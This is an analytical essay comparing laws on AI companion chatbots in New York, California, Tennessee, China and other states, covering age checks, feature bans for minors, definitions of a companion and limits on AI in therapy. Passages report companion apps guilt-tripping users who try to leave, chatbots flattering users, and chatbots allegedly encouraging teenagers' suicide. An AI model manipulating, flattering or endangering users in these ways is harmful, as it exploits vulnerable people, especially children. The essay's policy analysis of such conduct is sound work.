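An operator must meet two conditions before it offers any of the listed features. The user must not be a "covered minor", which means someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator must have used an acceptable method to establish that the user isn't one. Ruth meets the first condition, but the company hasn't met the second.

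Until other state rules on checking ages are in force, an operator may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor, so ticking a box that says "I am over 18" is not enough. Otherwise, the operator must use a reasonable method that is hard to get around. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to be kept.

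Under the New York State Senate's text, a company doesn't have to check anyone's age if it gives everyone the restricted version. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, instead reports that companies must verify users' ages from 1 January. Some companies may prefer the restricted version for a homework tool, but a companion app without memory or affection would lose most of what its customers pay for.

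The two conditions can work together, although the Business Council complained that they contradict each other because one depends on what the operator knows and the other makes it check everybody. If a 16-year-old gets past a reasonable check, the operator doesn't know that the user is a minor and hasn't broken the law. If the operator later learns that the user mentioned being in tenth grade, the restrictions apply. Without the duty to check, an operator could avoid the whole law by never asking users' ages.

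The rule still burdens adults who have done nothing wrong. Ruth must either prove her age or accept a version designed for children, and people who confide in chatbots about a divorce may be especially reluctant to identify themselves. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a think-tank report, advises against age checks for all users and recommends a "child flag system" instead. Under that system, Ruth would not have to prove her age, but a child nobody had flagged would get the full version.

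CCIA wanted the restrictions to apply only to children under 13, the cutoff in the main federal law on children's online privacy. It pointed out that a 16-year-old doing research for school uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old playing games. That is a good argument for treating the two differently, but it doesn't justify ending every protection at 13, including the clause on self-harm.

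### How the bill lost its ban on "I"

On 27 January 2026, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced a New York bill to restrict chatbot features for minors. Its first version, the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from describing themselves to children with "personal pronouns including but not limited to 'I', 'my' and 'me'".

In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Torney (2025), who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, listed personal pronouns, descriptions of feelings and expressions of opinion among the features that help AI companions create emotional bonds. The policy group ARI also counts first-person pronouns, jokes and imitated empathy as design choices that make a chatbot seem more like a person. It wants Congress to require a "non-personified default" for minors, under which a chatbot could provide information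 but not express emotion or loyalty.

The Business Council replied that the rule would make even a shopping assistant unsafe if it said, "I found three options for you." The example is convincing, because that sentence wouldn't make anyone fall in love with a chatbot. The wording was also broader than the drafters can have intended. "It" is a personal pronoun too, so a chatbot would have broken the rule by writing "This system can't open the file because it is too old" if "it" referred to the system.

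The New York State Senate removed the pronoun rule from the second version of the bill. None of the bill's versions gives a reason, so it isn't clear how much the business lobby's objection mattered. The bill now allows phrases like "I found" and "I can't open that file", but "I think" and "I feel" can still violate its clauses on opinions and emotions.

The attorney general could conceivably try to restore the rest. The Act lets her ban by regulation any other design feature that "simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship", and the first version listed pronouns as an example of such a feature. An operator would answer that legislators considered the rule and removed it. The operator's argument seems stronger, especially for a chatbot that uses "I" only to report search results.

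The table compares the main objections to the first version with the text that Hochul signed.

| Objection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Banning "I" would ruin ordinary conversation | Legislators dropped the ban |
| Injured users could sue for punitive damages | Only the attorney general can sue |
| In self-harm cases, courts would presume that the chatbot had contributed | Legislators dropped the presumption |
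| Developers would be liable for products they don't control | The duty now falls on operators |
| Nobody can tell what counts as flattery | The clause became broader |
| "Personal opinions" and "emotional appeals" are vague | The words remain, and now cover prompted answers expressly |
| The twelve-hour limit on memory is arbitrary | It remains |
| The attorney general can keep adding features | The power remains, and now includes features that deceive minors |
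| Operators get no chance to correct a mistake before facing penalties | They still don't |
| A chatbot that says it is an AI can still break the law | It still can |

The change to the rule on flattery was probably the most important of those that disadvantaged operators. The first version prohibited outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy" over the user's safety. Telling Ben that his poem was wonderful would hardly have endangered him, but the final version prohibits flattery of any kind. The new wording is easier to apply in one respect, since nobody has to prove a danger, but it also covers many harmless compliments.

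Other changes were smaller. The first version treated any suggestion that a chatbot was a character as unsafe, while the final one covers only characters that are human, alive or emotional. The second version added the clause on Jane's "non-sentient nature". The final one, oddly, no longer bans promoting "substantial physical harm to others". It also takes effect on a fixed date, which gives businesses 65 days from the signing. The earlier versions would have taken effect 180 days after becoming law, in late April 2027.

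CCIA's critical letter of 4 June still quoted the original clause on flattery, although the Assembly had printed the revised final text three days earlier, according to FastDemocracy's *Prohibits artificial intelligence companions from using features which are considered unsafe* (2026). Another of CCIA's examples still applies. The Act forbids encouraging a child "to self-isolate", which, read literally, could cover advice to stay at home with an infectious disease. A court would probably read the phrase more sensibly, but an extra sentence in the Act could have removed the doubt.

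The Assembly passed Gonzalez's bill unanimously, as Gioino (2026) reports in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*. But the complaint about vagueness continued after the vote. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

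### Should a warning be a defence?

The Business Council's objection to liability without deception concerns the purpose of a feature ban. The council argued that a company should be liable only when deception has occurred, not when its chatbot seems human but announces "I am an AI" in every interaction.

A defence for anyone who discloses makes some sense for a rule against claiming to be human. If Jane has just told Ben that it is an AI system, a joke about having a headache is unlikely to mislead him. But most of the New York clauses address a different danger. Ben may know that Jane is an AI system and still stay up until two in the morning because it says it will be lonely. The experiments on warning labels suggest that reminding him that Jane is software may change very little, so the defence would defeat most of the law's purpose.

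Not every clause needs to apply where there is no deception. A legislature could have allowed disclosure as a defence for the clause on being "human" or "alive", but not for those on emotional appeals and flattery. It could also have given operators a short period to correct an accidental breach, which would have addressed another of the Business Council's complaints without weakening the rules.

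### The sponsors' evidence

Gonzalez wrote the bill with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media. She argued in the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* that the longer legislators waited, the more children would be open to exploitation. Supporters often cite a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The group also reports that one in three found these conversations as satisfying as those with real friends. The figures show that a ban would affect many children, but they don't show how many came to harm.

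Supporters describe much more alarming cases. According to LaCasse, Hochul shared a letter at the signing from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. Hochul said that a chatbot had been "actively encouraging him". If so, the self-harm clause addresses what went wrong most directly, and legislators could have passed it without restricting opinions or compliments. Common Sense Media argues that the two are connected, because a child who regards a chatbot as a trusted friend finds it harder to recognise harmful advice. This is a plausible explanation of how harm happens, but it does not measure that harm.

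The clause on emotional appeals has better support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) analysed 1,200 real farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 43% of them, the app responded with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. If Ben types "I have to go to bed" and Jane answers "You're leaving me already?", the answer serves the company and does nothing for Ben, so it seems he would lose nothing if the law prevented it.

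However, these were companion apps, and S9051B also applies to assistants that might never do this. Nothing comparable supports the ban on opinions. There is also little reason to set the memory limit at twelve hours, since a chatbot could exploit something a child said ten minutes ago.

The law may eventually produce better evidence. From January, 17-year-olds in New York should get the restricted version, while 18-year-olds who prove their age can get the full one. Researchers could compare how attached the two groups become. The comparison would be weaker than a randomised trial, because the 18-year-olds who agree to an age check may be the keenest users, but it would test the ban on the people it is meant to protect.

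### Tennessee's proposed felony

New York regulates what an operator offers to users. Senator Massey's bill in Tennessee, SB 1493, would have addressed human-like behaviour earlier, by punishing people for how they trained a model.

PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes eight kinds of training that the bill would have made a Class A felony. Besides training a system to simulate a human being, they included knowingly training one to provide emotional support, act as a companion, or behave so that someone would feel they could become friends with it. Others covered training a system to pose as a licensed health professional, isolate people from their families, or encourage suicide or homicide. The AI policy writer Dean Ball put the sentence at 15 to 25 years.

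Unlike New York's law, the bill would have protected adults as well as children. It would also have let people sue if they had been harmed, and let courts order a company to switch off a system until the company had retrained it. Paul Hebert, founder of the AI Recovery Collective, supported the bill because, he said, ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions and paranoia and discouraged him from seeking human help. His account is a reason to take the risks to adults seriously, but the bill would have banned helpful emotional support as well as harmful.

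The word "knowingly" protected developers less than it might seem to. The definition of training included developing a large language model if the developer knew that someone would use it to teach another AI system. General training on human writing also gives a model most of what it needs to imitate a friend. A developer who knows this hasn't necessarily trained the model *to be* a friend, but few would want to rely on that distinction when they could face 15 years in prison.

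The bill would also have failed to cover some of the people who make a chatbot seem human. An operator can turn an existing model into Jane with a few lines in a system prompt, which probably doesn't count as training. The operator might have escaped the felony even if it told Jane to beg lonely customers to stay. New York's approach handles this better because it makes the operator responsible for what the finished product says, whether the behaviour comes from the training or the prompt.

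None of Massey's proposed offences became law, since the version that the governor signed only orders a study of AI.

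## Telling a companion from a tool

The same language model can act as a dental receptionist, a homework helper or a girlfriend, so legislators who want special rules for AI companions can't identify them by their underlying technology. The test they choose instead determines which businesses have to remind users that they are talking to a machine, and which have to prepare for users who mention suicide.

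### Five ways to draw the line

In *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (early 2026), Gluck and Fryc sorted the companion definitions in American bills by whether they depend on what the developer intended, what the system can do, or how it behaves. A law can also depend on how people actually use a product, or it can list the products it exempts. Most laws combine two or three of these methods.

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, identifies companions by the developer's intent. It would cover a system that the developer designed or marketed to simulate an interpersonal or emotional relationship. Developers know before release whether they intended this, and investigators can look for evidence in advertisements and design documents. But a company could advertise Jane as a "productivity partner" without changing how Jane talks. An intent test also leaves out products that nobody meant as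 companions, such as the assistant that 14-year-old Ben started using for homework and now tells about his friends.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. A chatbot that can act as a companion counts as one regardless of how the company advertises it, and an investigator can test this by talking to it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies, and expects more chatbots to meet the definition as AI improves. The main weakness of this approach is that a definition written for companion apps could eventually cover nearly every chatbot without legislators voting to extend it.

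New York's 2025 companion law relies more on behaviour over time, such as remembering users and asking about their feelings. Namvarpour and colleagues found similar behaviours behind teenagers' attachment to companions, so the test looks for the right things. However, a company can avoid the law by removing just one of the behaviours it lists. According to Gluck and Fryc, most bills that copied New York's approach kept the requirement that the questions be about emotions, but versions in Virginia and Tennessee dropped it. Under those versions, asking "What did you do today?" might be enough.

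A test based on use would cover Jane once Ben began to confide in it. This test comes closest to the purpose of such laws, and an operator couldn't avoid it by advertising the product as something else. But an operator can't know at release how people will use a product. Afterwards it can find out only by examining their conversations, and an operator that preferred not to know could choose not to examine them. One Utah bill avoids this problem by covering chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to attract minors and have at least a million monthly users. These criteria are easy to check, but they measure popularity more than companionship and would leave out an app with 20,000 devoted users.

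Lists of exempt products give honest businesses the most certainty, because a shop knows that its chatbot is there to help customers. But a company may later add small talk to a customer-service bot because customers like it. Whether the bot is still exempt then depends on words such as "solely" and "primarily", which can make an exemption very narrow or very wide.

### The operative words

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". Under the law, it must do so by remembering earlier conversations and preferences to personalise the exchange, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a continuing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

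The word "designed" also makes intent relevant. A company could argue that it designed the memory to save users time and never meant to simulate a relationship. The law also excludes customer-service systems, internal business tools, and any system "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance. To qualify for that last exclusion, a company must design the product for one of those purposes as well as advertise it that way. But a product designed "primarily" for such a purpose can still engage in a good deal of friendly conversation.

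AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) gives the text of SB 243, which defines a companion chatbot as one that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Meeting those needs includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition doesn't require the chatbot to ask about feelings unprompted, and FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* therefore calls it "slightly broader" than New York's. The difference is large for general-purpose assistants, because many can comfort a user who asks for it but don't start such conversations themselves.

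California also excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It excludes video game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm, sex or anything else outside the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The exclusions for games and speakers apply, roughly, only to systems that can't engage with emotional subjects. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that this limit applies to all the exclusions, but the one for customer service contains no such condition.

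S9051B, the New York law that restricts human-like features for children, has a far wider scope. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs" (New York State Senate, *S. 9051--B*, 2026). The system doesn't have to seem human, meet a social need or sustain a relationship. The law doesn't define "ongoing" or "adaptive", but a chatbot that takes account of the user's last message when it answers the next one probably meets both conditions. The law sounds much narrower than it is because it calls each of these products a "covered AI companion", and news reports by Levy and LaCasse describe it as a law about companion chatbots.

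The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' English summary, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to offer "ongoing emotional interaction". They do not cover customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education or scientific research.

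S9051B and the Chinese measures both require something "ongoing", but the Chinese measures also require it to be emotional, which excludes most shop assistants. It is less clear how firm China's exclusions are. Latham & Watkins present them as examples of services without continuing emotional interaction. If that is right, selling a virtual boyfriend as a work assistant would not exclude it, and a real work assistant that comforted its user every evening might lose the exclusion.

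### When users get a reminder

The four laws also differ in when operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine.

| Law | Notice at the start | Later reminders |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | For users of any age, but no more than once a day | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| California's SB 243 | For known minors, and for everyone if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | For known minors, at least every three hours |
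| New York's S9051B | None of its own | None of its own |
| China's measures | The provider must inform all users | For users who show signs of dependence, pop-ups and a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |

New York's reminder duty has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). An operator that ignores it risks a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). But the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. Suppose Ruth talks to a companion app from seven to nine, has dinner, and talks to it again from ten to midnight. The app must remind her at ten if this counts as one interaction, but needn't remind her if dinner split it into two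 conversations of two hours each.

In California, Ruth might get no notice. If the app is openly an AI girlfriend service, a reasonable person wouldn't think its characters were human, and the three-hour reminder is only for minors. New York would still require the app to remind her. It's unclear whether that would help her, because nobody has properly tested repeated reminders on companion users.

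SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, will soon change California's rule for minors. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion but deletes that law's special duties towards known minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces the three-hour reminder with a notice that operators must ensure is "reinforced periodically during extended interactions", but it sets no interval. TechNet, a technology trade association, had complained that companies would otherwise face two overlapping standards.

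The new notice starts on 1 July 2027, but the deletion has no delayed date, so it seems to take effect on 1 January, when most California laws do. In the legislative digest on CalMatters (2026), the July date also applies only to the new duties. If so, children in California will have no right to regular reminders for six months. SB 243's duty to take reasonable measures against producing sexually explicit images for minors would also lapse during that time, so the gap looks like a drafting accident.

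From July, a child in California will by default be able to use a companion chatbot for only one hour at a time and two hours a day, so few children would reach a three-hour reminder.

S9051B leaves New York's 2025 law in force, but it may reduce the number of children who get that law's reminders. It bars operators from offering children a chatbot that asks unprompted questions about their emotions. Those questions are also one of the three behaviours that make a system an AI companion under the 2025 law. If an operator removes them from the version Ben uses, it can argue that this version is no longer an AI companion and that it doesn't have to remind Ben every three hours. A court might reject that argument if the same system still asked adults such questions, but the drafters could have prevented the dispute by requiring reminders in S9051B itself.

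A similar argument is weaker in California. SB 1119 requires operators to turn off a chatbot's memory for children by default, and an operator might claim that a chatbot without memory can't sustain a relationship. But a parent can turn the memory back on, so the system is still capable of sustaining one.

### Five products under four laws

The table shows whether each law would apply to five products that use generative AI. The tutor remembers that a pupil was nervous about an exam. The toy is a bear that knows a child's name and chats about the child's day.

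| Product | New York's 2025 law | SB 243 | S9051B | China's measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic character app | Yes, if it asks about feelings unprompted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose assistant used as a confidant | Probably not | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Homework tutor that remembers exam nerves | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| Shop assistant | No | No | Yes, unless it can't discuss anything else | No |
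| Talking toy | Yes, if it asks about feelings unprompted | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The laws nearly agree that a romantic app is a companion. An app that only answered its users could avoid New York's 2025 law, even if some users considered themselves in a romantic relationship with it. Few companies are likely to try this, since unprompted questions such as "Are you feeling better today?" are a good way to bring customers back.

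The consequences for the app differ much more than the definitions do. China prohibits virtual partners for everyone under 18. S9051B lets children in New York use the app only without the listed features, which would remove most of the romance. Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from "expressing or simulating romantic interest" in a child.

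The homework tutor is harder to classify. Suppose it greets Ben with "You were nervous about Friday's test. How do you feel about it now?" It has remembered something and asked an emotional question unprompted, which are two of the three behaviours in New York's 2025 law. The third is a continuing dialogue about personal matters. One such question a week hardly counts, but the same question every evening, followed by a chat about Ben's friends, might. The tutor's developer could also claim the exclusion for research and technical assistance, although teaching algebra to a 14-year-old isn't obviously either.

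Under SB 243, whether a tutoring chatbot counts as a companion depends on whether calming a nervous pupil meets a "social need", which the law doesn't define. A chatbot that says "Lots of people find this hard" and moves on to the next question is easier to defend as a tool than one that invites the pupil to talk about being nervous. SB 1119 exempts colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational use, but has no equivalent exemption for schools.

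China excludes education, so an ordinary AI tutor should not be covered there, even if it is kind. S9051B has no exemption for education, so it covers the tutor. Even a company selling a tutor limited to algebra would have to persuade a court that tutoring counts as research, technical assistance or an efficiency improvement.

S9051B doesn't cover a doll that plays a recording of "I love you" when a child squeezes it, because the doll doesn't generate anything. It does cover a talking bear that generates its replies, and the bear isn't allowed to tell a child "I love you." This distinction is defensible because the doll says the same words to everyone, while the bear can say them in response to a child who mentions that nobody came to their birthday party.

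New York's 2025 law would not cover an AI toy bear that waited for the child to bring up feelings. Under China's measures, a child under 14 would need a guardian's consent to use the bear if it played a friend. If it played a big sister, it might count as a "virtual family member", which the measures forbid for all minors.

California has banned the manufacture and sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 1 January 2031, rather than relying on notices (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), the Assembly passed the law by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0. The law borrows SB 243's definition of a companion, so whether a toy can be sold depends on whether it can meet a child's "social needs", a phrase that is left undefined. A talking globe that answered geography questions and kept no memory of who asked them would be less likely to fall under the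 ban.

A company would find it harder to escape SB 867's definition of a toy than to qualify for New York's exclusion for office tools. The definition covers anything "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for children under 16 to play with. Because of the "or", it would still cover a bear designed for children if the company advertised it to adult collectors.

### A tool at eight, a companion by nine

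Nearly everyone would call a romantic app a companion. A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because its role can change within one conversation. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to fix a formula in her household budget. She mentions that the household now has only one income, and later she tells the assistant about her divorce. Then she goes back to the formula.

Jane remains a tool all evening if the law depends on how the company designed and sold it. Under a capability test, Jane is a companion all evening, even while correcting the formula, because it could have comforted Ruth at any point. Under New York's 2025 law, Jane's status depends on whether it ever brings up Ruth's feelings before she does. If it greets her the next day with "How are you holding up?", it begins to look like a companion. A test based on use would make Jane a companion at about twenty past eight and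 perhaps a tool again at half past nine.

The use test describes Ruth's evening best, but it would be the hardest to administer. If a reminder were due after three hours, it would be unclear whether to count from eight o'clock, twenty past, or the first sign of tears. An auditor also couldn't assess a product in advance if it became a companion only for the hour or so when Ruth needed one.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", because many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. A court needn't follow a committee's analysis, but TechNet also reads SB 243's definition as including general-purpose systems, and objected to SB 1119 partly for that reason.

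The committee also cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had announced that ChatGPT could "act like a friend". Such statements could also matter in New York, where a company that promotes its assistant as a friend will find it harder to show that it "primarily designed and marketed" the product for efficiency or research.

The committee's list of alleged harms gives a strong reason to include general-purpose assistants. It describes eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence involving a teenager or young adult, two concerning Character.AI and six concerning ChatGPT. These allegations are mostly unproven, ChatGPT has far more users than Character.AI, and three of its six cases involve planned violence, which has little to do with companionship. But in the other three, young people died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT, and a law limited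 to products sold as companions would not have applied.

One of the three was 16-year-old Adam Raine, after whom California named SB 1119. OpenAI supported the law even though it will probably apply to ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*).

An operator could try using software to detect when a conversation turns personal. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 conversations do, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would detect about 29 of the 30, but it would also flag about 49 of the other 970, so most of the flagged users would be asking about things like spreadsheets or recipes. These false flags hardly matter if Jane only adds a sentence saying that it is an AI system, but they matter more if Jane stops remembering things or demands proof of age.

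China's measures suggest a partial solution. A provider must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a human-like interaction service or adds such features to an existing one. If Jane's developer added a "girlfriend mode" to an office assistant, the new mode would need its own assessment, but the spreadsheet functions could stay as they were. This works well for features that a company adds deliberately, but it does less for Ruth, who started talking about her divorce without any special mode.

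### Exempt only if it can't change the subject

S9051B deals with products that change their role by basing most of its exemptions on what a chatbot cannot do. It exempts a system that an operator offers solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if the system is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". This condition closes a loophole in the 2025 law, which let a company rely on how it marketed an assistant even if the assistant could talk about other topics.

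An inspector can easily test this condition by telling a shoe shop's chatbot about a broken heart and seeing how it responds. Passing the test is harder, because a shop usually builds its chatbot by instructing a general-purpose model to discuss only shoes. Strictly speaking, the model can still change the subject, and a customer who words the request cleverly may get a poem about heartbreak.

It is also unclear what counts as a response. If a customer writes that her boyfriend has left her, the chatbot might answer, "I'm sorry to hear that. Can I help you with an order?" The first sentence is about the boyfriend, but a court would be unreasonable to treat ordinary politeness as a change of topic. The argument is stronger when Jane the dental receptionist reassures a patient who is frightened of an extraction, since calming patients is part of a receptionist's job.

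The condition could discourage helpful replies in emergencies. If a child tells the shoe shop's chatbot that they want to die, the best reply includes the number of a crisis line. That reply is outside the chatbot's purpose, and the exemption has no provision for emergencies. An attorney general would be unlikely to sue over the reply, but a cautious company might still block it.

If the shop lost the exemption, its chatbot could still sell shoes. It would mainly have to avoid flattery, opinions and human emotions when talking to customers who hadn't proved their age. The limits on memory could cause more trouble, because a shoe size might count as "personal to the user". In that case, the chatbot couldn't use the size that a 15-year-old gave it a week earlier.

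S9051B is more lenient toward workplace systems. Its exemption for internal business purposes and employee productivity covers systems that can also discuss other subjects. This law would therefore allow an employer's assistant to tell a 17-year-old apprentice who confides in it every lunch break that it had missed them. The exemption saves employers from checking their staff's ages, but it applies to young workers as well as adults.

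### Regulating the product or the behaviour

These difficulties would matter less if laws prohibited harmful behaviour wherever it occurred. A rule against pleading with users who are trying to leave could apply to a girlfriend app, a tutor and a shoe shop, so nobody would have to decide which of them was a companion. A shop whose chatbot never pleaded with anyone would have nothing to change. Ruth would have the same protection whether she was talking about the divorce or working on the formula.

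S9051B comes close to this, since it combines a very wide definition with a list of forbidden features. But a wide definition makes every vague word in the list more troublesome. It is reasonable to forbid "flattery" in a chatbot designed to win a child's affection, but it is less clear why the attorney general should be able to sue a shoe shop whose chatbot tells a 15-year-old that the red pair is a great choice.

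California's list is more careful in this respect. SB 1119 will require reasonable measures against praise "disproportionate to the context" and against a chatbot claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship with them. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute had asked legislators to add elements of New York's bill, and a teachers' union wanted a ban on simulating friendship with children. The final text covers romance and encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, but it doesn't forbid friendliness itself.

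Rules about behaviour can also amount to a ban on the product. In 2025 California legislators passed AB 1064, whose definition of a companion Gluck and Fryc place in the narrower New York group. The bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was "foreseeably capable" of specified harmful behaviour, but no developer can promise that a language model is incapable of saying something harmful. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using such chatbots. A "reasonable measures" standard is more realistic because it depends on what the operator did to prevent the behaviour.

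Some duties can't apply to a single sentence. An operator has to prepare for users in crisis before anyone mentions suicide, and an auditor needs to know which products to audit. Time limits and regular reminders also apply to a service as a whole. Legislators still need to define the product for these duties, and a definition that is too wide causes real problems. TechNet complained that SB 1119's rules would apply to a 17-year-old using a productivity assistant for school. The complaint is fair about time limits. By default, that student will lose access after two hours a day, even if the whole conversation has been about the French Revolution, and only a parent with a linked account can change the limit.

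Legislators could combine the two approaches. They could ban a short list of clearly harmful behaviours, such as pleading with a child not to leave, for every chatbot. The more burdensome duties could apply to products that companies sell as companions and to general-purpose assistants that many people use as companions. Operators could estimate how many people use an assistant this way from a sample of conversations with the names removed, instead of monitoring each user and changing the rules partway through a conversation.

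This would work only if operators had to check how people use their systems. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 would have required them to consider "empirical data from actual use" in their risk assessments, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version Newsom signed no longer mentions such data. Operators must report the results of any evaluations they carry out and justify relying only on public benchmarks, but a company could comply without finding out how many children like Ben had stopped asking about homework.

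## Therapists, coaches and licensed professions

Dentists need a licence, unlike receptionists. Suppose a patient sends Jane, a dental practice's AI receptionist, a photograph of a swollen gum. If Jane calls itself a hygienist, it claims a professional title. If it diagnoses an abscess and recommends an antibiotic, it does a dentist's work, whatever it calls itself. If it asks a dozen clinical questions and then promises that someone will ring back, it has neither claimed a title nor diagnosed anything, but the patient may reasonably believe they have had a proper assessment.

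A legislature can use any of three tests to restrict AI systems in licensed professions. A court looks at what the system or its operator claims under a title test, what the system does under a function test, and what a reasonable user would believe under a perception test. Most of the recent American laws apply these tests to mental health care. Therapy, unlike dentistry, is mostly talking, so a chatbot can imitate nearly all of a therapist's work.

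### The title, the work and the user's belief

California's AB 489 mainly restricts professional titles. Each health profession's licensing law already reserves certain words and letters for licence holders. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends those restrictions to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a reserved term in its "advertising or functionality", so they cover Jane's replies as well as its posters. The law also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. An "AI psychologist" probably breaks the rule on titles even though the name makes clear that it is an AI. The message "One of our nurses is typing" breaks the rule on implied humans if no nurse is involved. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* (2025). Licensing boards enforce it and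 can ask a court to stop violations.

Under Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since 1 July 2026, nobody who develops or deploys an AI system may "advertise or represent to the public" that it "is or is able to act as" a qualified mental health professional (LexBlog, 2026). The words "able to act as" make this wider than a ban on titles, because an operator could break the law by advertising Jane as a replacement for a therapist without calling it one. It is unclear whether "to the public" covers a reply to one user in a private chat. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $5,000, and injured users can sue. Machine Herald's *Tennessee Bans AI From Posing as a Mental Health Professional* (2026) reports that Maine and Nebraska followed within days, but an AI model wrote that article, so it is weak evidence of what Maine's LD 2082 forbids or whether it became law.

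Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB 1806), in force since August 2025, regulates the practice of therapy by allowing only licensed professionals to provide, advertise or offer it to the public, including through AI. The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. It exempts religious counselling, support from people who have had similar problems, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. The maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation.

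Nevada restricts both what providers claim about an AI system and what they program it to do. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since July 2025, bars AI providers from stating or implying that a system is a therapist, counsellor or doctor, or that users can get professional mental health care from it. It also bars them from offering a system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as practising such care if a human did it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. The word "specifically" probably excludes a general-purpose assistant that comforts a depressed user.

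Both states also restrict licensed therapists, and in one respect they restrict them more tightly than anyone else. A psychologist in Chicago may not let an AI system take part in "therapeutic communication" with her clients, which includes reassuring someone in distress. So she can't have Jane check on an anxious client between sessions, even if she reads every message afterwards. A company that employs no psychologists could let Jane send the same messages, provided the service as a whole didn't amount to therapy. That seems backwards, because the psychologist would be better able to notice a bad reply.

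California's SB 903 would have added a function test to the state's law on titles. An early version allowed AI systems to communicate with clients if the systems complied with medical privacy law and federal guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical software (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, *Bill Analysis*, 2026). The Assembly passed the final bill 74 to 1 and the Senate passed it 40 to 0, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026).

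Pennsylvania's HB 2100, which has been in a House committee since December 2025 according to LegiList's *HB 2100* (2025), contains the perception test. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2100* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as a generative AI system that holds conversations like those a person would have with a therapist. The system meets the definition only if its supplier also represents that it can provide therapy or help users manage or treat mental health conditions, or if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. A company could therefore come under the bill without using a professional title.

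If a chatbot meets this definition, the supplier may not sell users' conversations and must identify any advertising in them. The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI and not a human before the first use, after any gap of more than seven days, and whenever someone asks. Utah's HB 452 allows mental health chatbots on similar conditions, as MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026) explains. But another part of HB 2100 repeats much of the Illinois ban, so a chatbot that actually provided therapy would be illegal even if it disclosed that it was an AI. The disclosure, privacy and advertising rules would mostly matter for chatbots that help people manage a condition without treating it, and for those that only seem able to treat it.

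### A stress coach without a licence

Coaching, including stress coaching, generally requires no licence, so a law that applies human licensing rules to AI systems would generally not require a licence for an AI coach.

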